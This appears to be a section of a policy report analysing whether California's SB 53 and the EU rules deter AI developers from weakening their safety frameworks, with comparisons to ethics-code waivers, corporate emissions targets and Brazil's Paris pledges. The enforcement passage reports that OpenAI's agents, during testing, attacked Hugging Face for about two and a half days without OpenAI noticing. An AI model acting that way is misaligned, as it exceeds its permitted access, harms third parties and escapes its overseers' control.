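Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. The first is structural secrecy, an idea Diane Vaughan developed to explain NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a specialised organisation, each group sees only its own part of the work, so nobody sees how far the whole has drifted. In the case of a safety framework, the people who write the changelog would describe the changes they set out to make, theme by theme, and overlook individual commitments that changed along the way. The changelog would be incomplete, but its writers would have no reason to report strengthenings more often than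 weakenings.

The other explanation is decoupling, in which an organisation shows outsiders a formal structure that differs from what it does. A company doing this would advertise its new commitments and say less about the ones it had loosened.

Zhu thinks the large share of partly announced changes fits structural secrecy, while the gap between weakenings and strengthenings fits decoupling. He doesn't infer intent from either, because people who write a changelog may just be enthusiastic about the new practices they designed. His caution is justified. The case for decoupling is also weaker than he suggests, because the gap depends heavily on DeepMind and nearly vanishes on the lenient reading. Structural secrecy could account for most of what remains.

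A company that wanted to hide a weakening would also have better methods than an incomplete changelog, which may prompt readers to compare it with the text. It could replace the file without changing the version number, as Meta did in March 2025, or publish no account of its changes, as xAI did. Even those cases do not establish a motive. Drafts of the changelogs might show whether anyone listed a weakening and then deleted it, but outsiders do not have those drafts.

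## Does the duty to explain deter weakening?

There is little sign so far that having to publish reasons keeps developers from weakening their frameworks. After SB 53 took effect, weakenings made up a slightly smaller share of the changes Zhu traced, but chance or a different mix of companies could explain the fall. No developer is known to have paid a penalty under the law. Studies of corporate ethics codes and emissions targets suggest that disclosure has little effect when nobody follows up on it.

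### Why a published reason might deter

Suppose Larkfield wants its own staff to replace the outside team that tries to break its filters. Before 2026 it could have edited its framework without explaining why. Now, if it accepts that the edit is a material modification, it has to publish a justification, which a lawyer will probably check because SB 53 penalises materially misleading statements. If the real reason is that the outside team was expensive and kept breaking the filters, Larkfield would have to choose between the embarrassment of publishing that and the legal risk of giving another reason, so it might decide to keep the outside team.

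The embarrassment a company risks depends on who reads its reasons. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI developers often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Employees may be the most demanding readers, since they know whether the outside team was unnecessary. A regulator can also compare the published reason with internal documents, if it has the power to request them and is willing to use it.

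Larkfield could arguably satisfy the law with a true but vague sentence of explanation. The duty deters weakening only if employees, regulators or a court refuse to accept it.

### Why legal force might make promises weaker

SB 53 also gives Larkfield a reason to promise less. If its framework says that an outside team will try to break the filters before each release, Larkfield breaks the law the first time it skips that test. It can hardly break a promise of "appropriate testing". Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and a cautious lawyer will respond to that uncertainty with looser wording. The duty to explain adds to the pressure, because Larkfield can avoid having to justify lowering a promise later by leaving it out from the start.

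Larkfield could do all this in good faith. It might intend to hire outside testers every time but leave them out of the framework, so that a missed test would be an internal problem and not a breach of the law. Its practice would stay the same, but people outside the company would have no written commitment to hold it to.

A fine of at most $1 million per violation is unlikely to make a company with revenue above $500 million keep an expensive promise, or to deter it from making one. If the law has either effect, it probably works mainly through the cost of a lawsuit and the damage of a public finding that the company broke the law.

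A third possibility is that the duty changes what the public learns and leaves the commitments alone. The three accounts lead to different expectations.

| If the duty... | Weakenings after January 2026 | Developers' accounts of changes | Wording of the documents the law binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| deters | A smaller share of changes | Fuller, because companies make mainly the changes they can defend | As firm as before, or firmer |
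| only records | About the same share | Fuller | No firmer or weaker than before |
| backfires | A larger share | Fuller or thinner | Fewer precise promises, and new ones that are vague or repeat the legal minimum |

A developer might also keep its old promises, because removing them would attract attention, while wording new ones cautiously. These two responses could cancel out in any overall count.

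### Before and after SB 53

Zhu uses 1 January 2026 to divide the revisions he traced into two groups of six. xAI published no account of its four revisions, so he can measure disclosure in only three of the earlier ones and five of the later ones.

| | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed commitments that the developer weakened, removed or relocated | 113 of 144 (78%) | 117 of 162 (72%) | Down 6 points |
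| Changes the developer failed to identify (strict) | 92 of 153 (60%) | 160 of 239 (67%) | Up 7 points |
| Changes the developer left out altogether (lenient) | 35 of 153 (23%) | 83 of 239 (35%) | Up 12 points |

The first row slightly supports the view that the duty deters weakening, and the other two count against the view that it improves the record, but none of the three is strong evidence. The fall of 6 points has a standard error of about 5, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 3. That range is too narrow because the changes within one revision are not independent.

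The 12-point rise in omissions looks more reliable, but it is also based on eight revisions. Of the 56 ways to choose three of the eight as the "before" group, ten produce a rise at least as large as the observed one. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from the before-and-after comparison and notes only that omissions did not fall when the duty began.

A bigger problem is that the two periods don't cover all the same companies. OpenAI, which weakened 30 of the 32 existing commitments it changed, has traced revisions only from before January 2026, while Meta, which weakened fewer than half of those it changed, has them only from afterwards. Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have traced revisions in both periods.

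| Developer | Weakening share before | Weakening share after |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 93% |
| Google DeepMind | 74% | 38% |
| xAI | 59% | 71% |
| All three together | 74% | 78% |

Among these three, the share of weakenings rose slightly. The overall figure therefore fell because the mix of companies changed, and its fall is not evidence that any particular company became more reluctant to weaken its framework.

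### What the comparison cannot detect

The duty probably did not cover some of the later revisions. Anthropic's version 3.0 accounts for 56 of the 117 later weakenings, but it revised a voluntary policy that SB 53 probably does not cover. Without it, the later share falls to 60 per cent, which is more consistent with deterrence. But the remaining group includes Naver's framework, although Naver may not have trained a model above the law's computing threshold, and xAI's June framework, which does not mention SB 53. The count excludes Anthropic's compliance framework, the document the law most clearly binds, because Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier versions that Zhu would have needed.

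The earlier group is a poor baseline too, because 54 of its 144 changes came after the EU's duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. If the dividing line is moved to August 2025, the share of changes that weaken a framework falls from 87 per cent before the line to 70 per cent after it. But the earlier group then consists almost entirely of two large rewrites, Anthropic's in October 2024 and OpenAI's in April 2025, so the drop is weak evidence of deterrence. Someone who chose the dividing line after seeing the numbers could argue either that the duties deter weakening or that they don't.

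Between 2025 and 2026, models also became much more capable, competition intensified, and companies learned which of their early thresholds worked. Any of these changes could have affected how developers revised their frameworks. Isolating the law's effect would require a comparison with similar developers it did not cover, but too few of those have revised a framework.

Finally, successful deterrence leaves almost no public evidence. If Larkfield drops the edit because its lawyers ask for a reason and nobody has a good one, outsiders see only an unchanged sentence. OpenAI, for example, said in August 2026 that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, which still requires it to halt development in some circumstances, but it had published no new version by September. It may have hesitated to weaken that clause or just been busy, and outsiders can't tell which.

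The duty to explain changes did not stop developers from revising their frameworks. Zhu's collection contains nine new versions from October 2024 to December 2025 and ten from February to July 2026. Anthropic accounts for five of those ten, and the law's yearly review may have prompted others. These counts don't show how the duty affected individual commitments.

### Are developers promising less?

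Developers added more commitments in the later revisions, which contradicts the simplest version of the backfire argument, that legal force makes companies afraid to add them. They added 121 in the six later revisions, compared with 52 in the six earlier ones. Meta alone added 57 of the 121, but the other five later revisions still averaged about 13 each, up from about nine in the earlier ones.

These additions are poor evidence of deterrence too. Many cover subjects that SB 53 or the EU Code prescribes, so they are better evidence for rules about content than for a duty to give reasons. They can also be weak, and a new commitment to publish something "as appropriate" counts the same in Zhu's data as a commitment to withhold a model.

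A subtler version of the argument predicts that promises will become more numerous but less precise. Zhu found that commitments about triggers and thresholds repeatedly lost their numbers. xAI dropped its numerical release limits in June 2026, when a precise limit in a statutory framework could have led to a fine. But DeepMind had removed the "2x" and the dates from its research threshold in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Companies evidently have reasons besides liability to prefer vague thresholds, such as the difficulty of choosing a good number.

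The best direct evidence is Microsoft's decision to lengthen its review interval "to align with regulatory obligations". But that was one modest change, and liability may not have been the motive.

### Better records, in places

Some companies have improved how they present changes to their frameworks. Meta replaced a file without comment in March 2025, but published a changelog with its new framework in April 2026. Microsoft included a changelog in its first numbered or dated revision. DeepMind described versions 2.0 and 3.0 in announcement posts, then put an itemised list of changes in version 3.1 itself. Anthropic's compliance framework also has a changelog, although Anthropic did not promise one in its announcement of the law's benefits.

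The law may have helped to produce these changelogs. The EU Code requires one, and Microsoft and Google have signed it. Meta has not signed the Code, and SB 53 requires only a justification, so Meta went beyond what either required. Some good practice also predates California's duty to explain, since Anthropic published its first redline in May 2025.

A simple count overstates the improvement. Developers published an account for three of the six earlier revisions and five of the six later ones. All four missing accounts are xAI's. xAI published none in either period, and the ratio improved because it revised its framework three times in the earlier period and once in the later one.

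Publishing a changelog also does not guarantee that it is useful. Microsoft's first attempt had the worst strict rate of the eight accounts, while DeepMind's list for version 3.1 had the best. So far, the duty has produced more documents presented as descriptions of changes, without a matching rise in the share of changes that readers can learn about from them.

### Enforcement by December 2026

Deterrence depends on whether companies expect the law to be enforced. By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months with no publicly known penalty. When the Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, Nolan (2026) reported that a violation could expose OpenAI to millions of dollars in fines. Ten months later, the complaint had produced no public ruling. The state is also not known to have acted on xAI's failure to publish a justification in June, a simpler case because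 an investigator could confirm the failure without interpreting a technical threshold.

California acted against OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face, but mainly under older laws. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September. His department said it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with Californian law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

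The caption of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. He blames the company's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The case therefore concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, and a win for the state would not establish that developers must explain why they weakened a framework.

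The lawsuit could still affect what developers write. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran these tests "under strict control and with constant oversight". If the state wins on that point, companies will learn that it can use their reassuring statements against them under general consumer law, wherever they publish them. They could respond by supervising their models more closely or by reassuring people less. Reassuring people less takes almost no effort, so the lawsuit, like SB 53, could discourage public assurances as well as encourage safer practices.

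The EU record is even shorter. The Commission gained its power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026, almost four weeks after the last revision in Zhu's comparison. His data therefore cannot show how developers behave when a weak framework might contribute to a fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

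The Commission's first use of its new powers is also about the hacks. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about how far the AI Act reached. Stanciuc wrote on 6 December that formal proceedings could open that month. If they open, the Commission may ask whether OpenAI and Anthropic followed their frameworks. It has not publicly challenged any developer for weakening its framework.

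### What happened when companies had to disclose ethics waivers

Because AI disclosure rules have such a short record, older ones are a useful guide. Section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed, closely resembles SB 53's duty. Enron's board had allowed senior executives to take lucrative stakes in entities used to move assets off the company's books. Section 406 requires public companies to disclose whether they have a code of ethics for senior financial officers. They must also promptly disclose any change to the code and any waiver, meaning permission to depart from it. As under California's SB 53, each company writes its own rules and must disclose changes to them.

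Rodrigues and Stegemoller, in *Placebo Ethics*, found that 200 randomly chosen companies had disclosed only one waiver in five years. To check whether this was because their executives had no conflicts of interest, they looked at the business deals with insiders that a separate rule requires companies to report once a year, whatever their codes say. They found 33 instances in which a company seemed to have broken Section 406. In another 70, the company's code was too weak to forbid the kind of conflict that prompted the law, so no waiver was necessary.

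They also looked at all 36 waivers that public companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, in the six years after the law passed. Share prices generally did not react to these filings, which suggests that companies disclosed the harmless waivers and handled the rest in less visible ways.

The 70 weak codes are what we would expect if the backfire argument is correct. Truth on the Market (2010), a blog on law and economics, argues that publishing a waiver has drawbacks for a company, and that rewriting the code so that it needs no waiver may have fewer. If the company rewrites the code, the conduct continues and the public learns less about it than before. Rodrigues similarly warns in *From Loyalty to Conflict* that the rule "may have the perverse effect" of encouraging weaker codes.

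As the same blog post notes, the main weakness in this evidence is that Rodrigues and Stegemoller did not compare the codes with those from before 2002, so the codes may already have been weak before then. Their study shows that promises can be weak under a disclosure rule, but not whether the rule made them weak.

Langevoort (2010), in *Placebo Statutes?*, explains the failure differently. The SEC defined a waiver as approval of a "material departure" from the code. Many codes allow a conflict of interest if independent directors review it and find it fair, and the rule did not settle whether that approval counted as a departure. An American Bar Association committee wrote to the SEC arguing that it did not. The SEC said nothing, lawyers adopted the convenient reading, and no prominent case challenged it. The outcome does not surprise Langevoort, who thinks Congress never designed the provision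 to achieve much. He also denies that a sound code has to ban every deal with an insider. If he is right, some of the 70 codes were ordinary rather than diluted.

SB 53 leaves a similar gap because it does not define "material modification". If a few companies decide that small edits need no justification and the Attorney General does not object, that reading could become standard practice without anyone arguing for it in court. On Langevoort's account, then, the first few years of enforcement matter more than the wording of the duty.

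The comparison is imperfect. Section 406 covers changes to a code as well as waivers, but Rodrigues and Stegemoller measured only waivers. A waiver is a single exception to a rule that stays in place, so it is closer to OpenAI's reading of its framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex case than to a new version of the framework. SB 53 also requires a framework to cover ten subjects, which makes it harder for a developer to avoid the duty by writing almost nothing. Safety frameworks also get more scrutiny. Only about a dozen developers have them, and a handful of watchdogs and researchers read them closely, whereas thousands of public companies have ethics codes that few people study.

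Section 406 requires a company to disclose a waiver of its code, but does not itself punish the company for breaking it. California's SB 53, by contrast, penalises a developer for departing from its framework. This makes California's position worse, because the developer has a stronger reason to write promises that are impossible to break.

### What happened to companies' 2020 emissions targets

Companies that set climate targets faced no disclosure rule comparable to the unenforced one for ethics codes, so their record tests the effect of reputation without such a rule. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, research later published in *Nature Climate Change*, Lu, Kim and Jiang followed 1,041 companies that had publicly promised to cut their greenhouse-gas emissions by 2020.

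| What the researchers found | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The company reported meeting its target | 633 | 61% |
| The company missed its target | 88 | 8% |
| No information about the outcome in 2020 or later | 320 | 31% |

For every company that visibly missed its climate target, more than three stopped mentioning theirs. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of the airline Finnair, which left its 2020 target out of that year's financial statements and included new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

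The companies that missed their targets suffered little. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies, but only 26 reports acknowledged the miss, 16 of them in explicit words such as "missing". None of the 88 issued a press release about missing its target. The researchers found no significant effect on share prices, trading volumes, shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage or environmental ratings. By contrast, new targets received wide coverage, and some rating agencies treated setting a target as good news in itself.

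If AI developers face the same incentives, they can gain more from announcing a new safety commitment than they lose by dropping an old one. That would fit how Meta presented its 2026 framework. The company stressed the framework's greater rigour in its announcement and mentioned the softer consequences only in the changelog.

Records also matter because journalists evidently worked from what companies disclosed. News outlets reported on only three of the 88 failures, all of which the companies had already admitted, and Lu and colleagues found no coverage of the targets that had disappeared. A duty to explain could therefore support deterrence by giving critics a starting point, but only if the company mentions the weakening in its explanation. Even then, the failure may go unreported, since 23 of the 26 companies that admitted falling short received no coverage.

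This comparison also has limits. Most importantly, no rule required these companies to explain an abandoned target, so the study cannot show whether such a rule would have worked. "Disappeared" means that the researchers could not find an outcome, so some of those companies may have met their targets. An emissions target also has a number and an end date, which make failure easy to define, whereas a safety framework has no final year in which anyone must check it. On the other hand, when a developer removes a commitment from a published framework, critics can compare the new version with the old one, and there are few enough frameworks for them to do so.

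### Does the duty record without deterring?

The evidence only partly supports the claim that the duty "records but does not deter". Developers still weaken their frameworks, as Microsoft, Meta and xAI all did in the first six months of 2026. But nobody can yet say whether the duty affects how much they weaken them. The before-and-after figures do not rule out a useful reduction or a small increase, and outsiders cannot see the edits that a company considered and dropped.

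The duty to justify changes has not prevented weakening and has recorded it poorly. One developer has ignored the duty or considers itself exempt, and the others' accounts are no more complete than before. California also guarantees that the public can read the new text of a statutory framework, which is much more useful because a determined reader with a copy of the old version can find every change.

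The backfire argument also deserves serious consideration, though the evidence for it is weaker than its reasoning. It rests on one explicit example in AI and an analogy to a case whose cause is unproven. Since the law took effect, however, developers have added more commitments. The strongest evidence for the argument may be the statutory frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic, which the companies wrote knowing they could be fined for breaching them. Both cover the risks that the law names, but neither contains a commitment as strict as OpenAI's voluntary promise to halt development.

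## Is there a parallel in national climate pledges?

Under the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty of 2015, countries write their own pledges and rely largely on publicity to hold one another to them, much as AI developers do with safety frameworks. Unlike SB 53 and the EU Code, the treaty sets a direction for revisions, with each pledge expected to "represent a progression" beyond the last. Brazil and Mexico still weakened their pledges in December 2020. Both later reversed course, but the progression norm's clearest effect has been to give critics and courts a standard to cite.

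### How the treaty handles revision

The UN's *Paris Agreement* requires each country to "prepare, communicate and maintain" a series of climate pledges, formally called nationally determined contributions, and to submit one every five years. Two provisions cover changes to these pledges.

Under Article 4.3, each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the current one and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", allowing for its responsibilities, capabilities and circumstances. Under Article 4.11, a country "may at any time adjust" its existing pledge "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". The treaty does not define progression, and neither article expressly forbids a weaker pledge.

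Three years later, governments agreed on what a country should explain about its pledge. Under UNFCCC's *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section of decision 1/CP.21* (2018), each country describes how it "has addressed Article 4, paragraph 3", so it has to address the direction of the change as well as the reasons for it. The guidance also covers two ways of weakening a pledge that have close parallels in safety frameworks. A country that updates the baseline for its target must report the change transparently. It should also strive to keep covering any category of emissions it has previously included, and explain any it leaves out. A comparable rule for AI developers would have required Anthropic to explain why it dropped cyberattacks from its voluntary policy.

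However, the guidance is mandatory only from each country's second pledge onward. For first pledges, including any updates made by 2020, it "strongly encourages" countries to provide the information. Even when the guidance is mandatory, countries must provide the information only "as applicable" to the pledge they have chosen to make.

### Does "will" create a duty?

In 2017, as the United States debated whether to stay in the Paris Agreement, the climate policy group C2ES argued in *Legal Issues Related to the Paris Agreement* that the country could lawfully lower its pledge. The paper, written with contributions from the former State Department lawyer Susan Biniaz and the law professor Daniel Bodansky, interprets the duty to "maintain" a pledge as a duty always to have one, not to keep any particular one. On this reading, Article 4.11 encourages countries to raise their pledges but does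 not prohibit lowering them.

C2ES adds that the negotiators considered banning downward revisions but decided against it. Some feared that countries would offer less if they could never retreat, which is the same worry as in the backfire argument about SB 53. Others thought the agreement would last longer if a country in difficulty could lower its pledge instead of leaving. This second argument looked weaker a month after the brief appeared, when the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave, even though it could have stayed and promised less.

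*States' Obligations in Relation to Nationally Determined Contributions under the Paris Agreement* (Shmakova, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same negotiations, that the agreement generally prohibits countries from weakening their pledges. Drafts from 2015 contained several clauses that would have let countries do so, for example after an extreme natural disaster or if promised finance did not reach a developing country, but the negotiators dropped them all.

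But one of the options Shmakova quotes reads "No other adjustments allowed", which in context would have ruled out any downward change. The negotiators dropped that too, so they rejected both explicit permission to weaken a pledge and an explicit ban on doing so. This suggests that they left the question open because they could not agree on it.

In a unanimous advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, held that Article 4.3 uses "will" in "a prescriptive sense", so a country's pledges "must become more demanding over time". It did not define what counts as more demanding. The court also rejected the view that nobody could review the content of a country's pledge, which Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that the United States and Kuwait had argued. Advisory opinions do not bind governments, but other courts give them considerable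 weight.

The Court reasoned that the treaty's duty to be transparent about pledges would be "meaningless" if countries could promise whatever they liked. That goes too far, because readers can judge a published promise by their own standards even when the law sets none. SB 53 depends on readers doing this.

Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, supports the Court's aims but disagrees with its reading of "will" in Article 4.3. She was counsel for Vanuatu, which led the states asking for strong obligations, so her objection carries some extra weight. Of the nineteen paragraphs on cutting emissions in Article 4, she counts eleven that use "shall", the usual word for a duty. Three use "will", and in the two besides Article 4.3 it only makes a prediction, such as that emissions "will take longer" to peak in developing countries. She concludes that Article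 4.3 expresses a strong expectation but not an obligation.

On the wording alone she has the better case, because the negotiators had "shall" available and used it all around this sentence. In practice, though, the dispute changes little within the treaty's own institutions, since none of them may judge whether a pledge is good enough:

- Expert reviewers check the information a country submits, but the rules forbid them to review the adequacy of its pledge.
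- A stocktake every five years assesses the progress of all countries together and never of one alone.
- The compliance committee has opened proceedings against 171 parties for failing to submit a pledge, but it has no authority to consider what a pledge contains.

A country that submits a weaker pledge on time therefore faces no action from the committee. Any pressure has to come from critics, other governments or courts outside the treaty system.

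### How Brazil's target grew by 400 million tonnes

Brazil showed how a pledge can weaken while its headline figure stays the same. In 2015 it promised that its emissions in 2030 would be 43 per cent below their 2005 level, which it then put at 2.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. In December 2020 it confirmed the 43 per cent but, as The Brazilian Report explains, changed the 2005 figure to 2.8 billion tonnes. A 43 per cent cut leaves 57 per cent of the baseline, so the emissions allowed in 2030 were:

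- under the 2015 pledge, 2.1 × 0.57 = 1.2 billion tonnes
- under the 2020 pledge, 2.8 × 0.57 = 1.6 billion tonnes

Brazil had allowed itself to emit another 400 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. Greenpeace calculated that Brazil would have had to promise a 57 per cent cut to match its 2015 pledge, and called the change a "pedalada", a Brazilian term for an accounting trick.

The new baseline came from an improvement in Brazil's method for estimating emissions from land use, which gave a higher figure for 2005. The government could have argued that if the estimates for later years rose in proportion, a 43 per cent cut would take as much effort as before, and keeping to 1.2 billion tonnes would take more. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of trickery, but a pledge that demands the same effort as the last one is not a progression. Other parts of the document also weaken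 that defence. Climate Action Tracker (2021), a project that assesses national targets, estimated that the 2030 target would let Brazil's emissions, excluding land use and forests, rise 27 per cent above their level in 2016, when it ratified the agreement. The government had also removed every reference to stopping illegal deforestation and restoring forests.

ISIpedia's *Short introduction on Brazil's emissions* notes that the 2030 target, which had been only indicative, was now a commitment. In the terms used for safety frameworks, Brazil made its pledge more binding while reducing what it required.

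Shmakova's account of Brazil's 2020 document shows that the question about progression achieved little. Brazil answered it, as many countries do, by comparing its new targets with its old ones. It also compared its contribution with those of developed countries and judged its own the most ambitious, but gave no specific indicators. A reader could not have learned from the percentages alone that the target had moved.

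It is also doubtful that Brazil broke a rule. It submitted the document as an update to its first pledge, not as a second pledge, so Article 4.11 applied more directly than Article 4.3, and the 2018 guidance was not yet mandatory. C2ES's reading would allow what Brazil did, but Shmakova's would not, because she thinks Article 4.11 allows only upward adjustments.

### The correction

Critics found the change quickly. Climate Action Tracker's *Climate Target Update Tracker* concluded that Brazil had "effectively" weakened targets that were "unchanged on paper". Climate Action Network's *Brazil’s NDC Magic*, an item in a campaigners' newsletter, reported that by the UN climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021, Brazil had been sued for violating the Paris Agreement and the UN Environment Programme had singled it out for lowering its ambition.

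At that conference Brazil announced a 50 per cent cut, which it presented as a more ambitious goal. But it also revised the baseline again, which left the target slightly weaker than the one from 2015. *What should Brazil do?*, a briefing on the pledge that Brazil formally submitted in 2022, puts the allowed emissions at 1,281 million tonnes, 73 million more than under the 2015 pledge, although the newsletter had calculated that the two levels were the same. In 2023, after a change of government, Brazil raised the cut to 53 per cent, which restored the original level.

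| Brazil's pledge | Baseline for 2005 (billion tonnes) | Promised cut by 2030 | Emissions allowed in 2030 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.1 | 43% | 1.20 |
| December 2020 | 2.8 | 43% | 1.60 |
| 2022 | 2.56 | 50% | 1.28 |
| 2023 | 2.56 | 53% | 1.20 |

The promised cut rose by ten percentage points over eight years, but the emissions it allowed did not fall. Brazil's next pledge was harder to manipulate. *Brazil submits to the UN its new NDC* (2024), from Brazil's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the 2035 target both as a cut of 59 to 67 per cent from 2005 levels and as emissions of 850 million to 1.05 billion tonnes. If Brazil revises its estimate of 2005 emissions again, the two targets will no longer match, and anyone can ask which one it intends to keep.

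Mexico made a smaller change of the same kind in December 2020. It kept its promised cut of 22 per cent but measured it from a slightly higher projection of its future emissions. The Mexican branch of an environmental group went to court, and in 2021 federal judges provisionally suspended the new pledge, which restored the older, stricter one. The following year Mexico raised the cut to 35 per cent. Of the examples here, this is the closest to direct enforcement, though a national court acted under national law, not a body set up under the treaty.

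### The same manoeuvre in a safety framework

Larkfield could change a capability threshold in the same way that Brazil changed its target. Under its corrected threshold, a model needs Level 3 safeguards if it raises novices' success rate in the laboratory exercise more than ten percentage points above their rate with a search engine. That rate is 11 per cent, so the threshold is 21 per cent. Suppose Larkfield then changes the comparison from a search engine to "freely available tools", which now include other companies' chatbots. With those tools, 18 per cent of novices succeed, so the threshold rises to 28 per cent. A model that brings novices to 25 per cent would no longer need the safeguards, although the margin is still ten percentage points.

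Larkfield would have a defence much like Brazil's. The new comparison is arguably more accurate, because a would-be attacker can use those chatbots. But Larkfield could adopt it and still change the ten-point margin, just as Brazil could have used better data on land use and still changed the 43 per cent cut.

AI developers have both loosened and fixed the baselines in their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind loosened the baseline in its threshold for automated research when it replaced the years 2020–2024 with "historical rates". In 2025, OpenAI fixed its baseline for biological threats at the tools available in 2021. The fixed date prevents a moving baseline from shifting the threshold, just as stating the target in tonnes does in Brazil's 2024 pledge.

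Outsiders can check more in Brazil's case than in Larkfield's. Anyone with both of Brazil's baselines could work out the missing 400 million tonnes by multiplication. To find the equivalent figure for Larkfield, a critic would need two sets of results from the exercise, one with a search engine and one with the chatbots, and Larkfield does not have to publish either.

### Which way has a framework moved?

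A progression norm is only useful if people can tell whether a revision complies with it. This is fairly easy for climate pledges, because most of a pledge's effect can be expressed as a single number for emissions. Safeguards have no common unit. When Meta revised its framework in April 2026, it added far more commitments than it weakened, but it did weaken the instruction to stop developing a model rated "critical". Reasonable people could disagree about whether the new reports and assessments outweigh that change, and so about whether the framework as a whole progressed.

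The difficulty is smaller for single commitments, since the AI models used to check Zhu's coding almost always gave the same direction of change as he did. So a developer could state the direction of each change, and others could verify it, even though nobody can add the changes up.

Climate pledges can also change in ways that emissions figures don't capture. Brazil's 2020 pledge had a looser target, a firmer obligation and no mention of illegal deforestation, but only the looser target affects the calculated emissions. Governments take advantage of this. Shmakova examined every pledge that 16 parties had submitted and found that they cited better reporting, new legislation and a different type of target, as well as higher targets, as evidence of progression. Singapore, for example, pointed to improvements in transparency. Anthropic could have argued in the same way that version 3.0 of its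 policy was a progression, because the revision that gave up the commitment to pause also introduced detailed Risk Reports.

### Did a stated direction change what countries did?

Brazil's method in 2020 was much the same as one it had used in 2010, before there was a treaty clause on progression. Climate Action Tracker (2020) records that in January 2010 Brazil pledged to keep its 2020 emissions between 36.1 and 38.9 per cent below a projected 2.7 billion tonnes. When it wrote the pledge into national law that December, it kept the percentages but raised the projection to 3.2 billion tonnes, which allowed about 300 million tonnes more. The law was stronger in one respect, since unlike the international pledge it did not depend on foreign funding.

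There is some evidence on the other side. Brazil began to reverse the 2020 change within a year, under the same president who had made it, at a conference where it was criticized for moving backwards. The norm may have made that criticism harder to dismiss. But Brazil was also under pressure over record fires and rising deforestation in the Amazon, and it restored the 2015 level only after voters had replaced the government. The norm might have contributed to either step, but its effect can't be separated from the effects of these other factors.

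Neither Brazil nor Mexico openly announced a smaller cut in 2020. Perhaps the progression norm makes an open retreat embarrassing, so governments that want to retreat do it without changing the headline figure. If so, a similar norm for AI developers might lead them to weaken their frameworks by changing definitions instead of the verbs in their commitments, which fewer readers would notice. But two countries are too few to establish this, and Brazil's 2010 manoeuvre shows that a government may choose to change the baseline even without such a norm.

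The round of pledges due in 2025 showed that countries can avoid the question more simply by submitting nothing. The UN moved the deadline from February to the end of September, but its summary still covered only 64 new pledges. Countries said that the global stocktake had informed about 88 per cent of these pledges, but they described their targets as consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C in only 23 per cent. Rajamani adds that the vast majority of targets for 2035 fall short of that goal. These findings concern whether the pledges are sufficient, not whether they improved, since a country can promise more than last time and still promise far too little.

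### A standard for critics and courts

The case that the norm gives critics a standard for judging pledges is stronger than the case that it deters countries from weakening them. Because of Article 4.3, critics could accuse Brazil of doing the opposite of what it had agreed to do, rather than only of setting a weak target. That accusation takes less expertise to understand and is harder to answer. Greenpeace made this argument when it wrote that the 2020 pledge conflicted with the spirit of an agreement built on successive increases.

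Judges have begun to treat progression, the expectation that each pledge will be stronger than the last, as law. Two months before the International Court of Justice gave its opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that a weaker pledge is generally contrary to the Paris Agreement and needs an objective justification. ClientEarth (2026), a group of environmental lawyers, has since published notes on how to use the International Court's opinion in cases against governments. So far, though, the opinion has been influential mainly on other points. In January 2026 a court in The Hague cited it when finding Dutch climate policy unlawful, but relied on its passages on the 1.5°C limit, not those on progression.

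Governments have paid less attention. The decisions of the 2025 climate conference, held four months after the opinion, do not mention it, and Rajamani found references to it only in the recent pledges of small island states such as Tuvalu and Vanuatu. The UN General Assembly later passed a resolution supporting the opinion, by 141 votes to 8. The vote suggests broad approval, but voting for a principle is much easier for a government than applying it to its own target.

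Critics of AI developers have no equivalent to Article 4.3. They can complain that a developer gave a poor reason for a change, or none, but SB 53 and the EU Code impose the same duties whether the change strengthens or weakens a commitment. Even xAI's removal of its numerical release limits might have needed only a sentence or two of justification.

California, unlike the Paris system, penalizes misleading statements. Brazil could call its 2020 pledge the most ambitious, and no treaty body could object. If a developer had to tell Californians whether each changed commitment was now stronger or weaker, it would take a legal risk by answering wrongly. Under that requirement, Microsoft could not have described its less frequent discussions only as "adjusting" the schedule.

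## What would a rule against weakening look like?

Rules against weakening could range from making developers list what they changed to setting by law what every framework must contain. Intermediate rules could delay a weakening, require outside review of the reasons for it, or prohibit it unless the developer can show one of a few accepted grounds. No enacted or pending AI law is known to contain such a prohibition, but American water law has had one since 1987. A similar rule for safety frameworks would probably have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment in February 2026. It would also make companies warier of promising anything, so it would work best alongside minimum content set by law.

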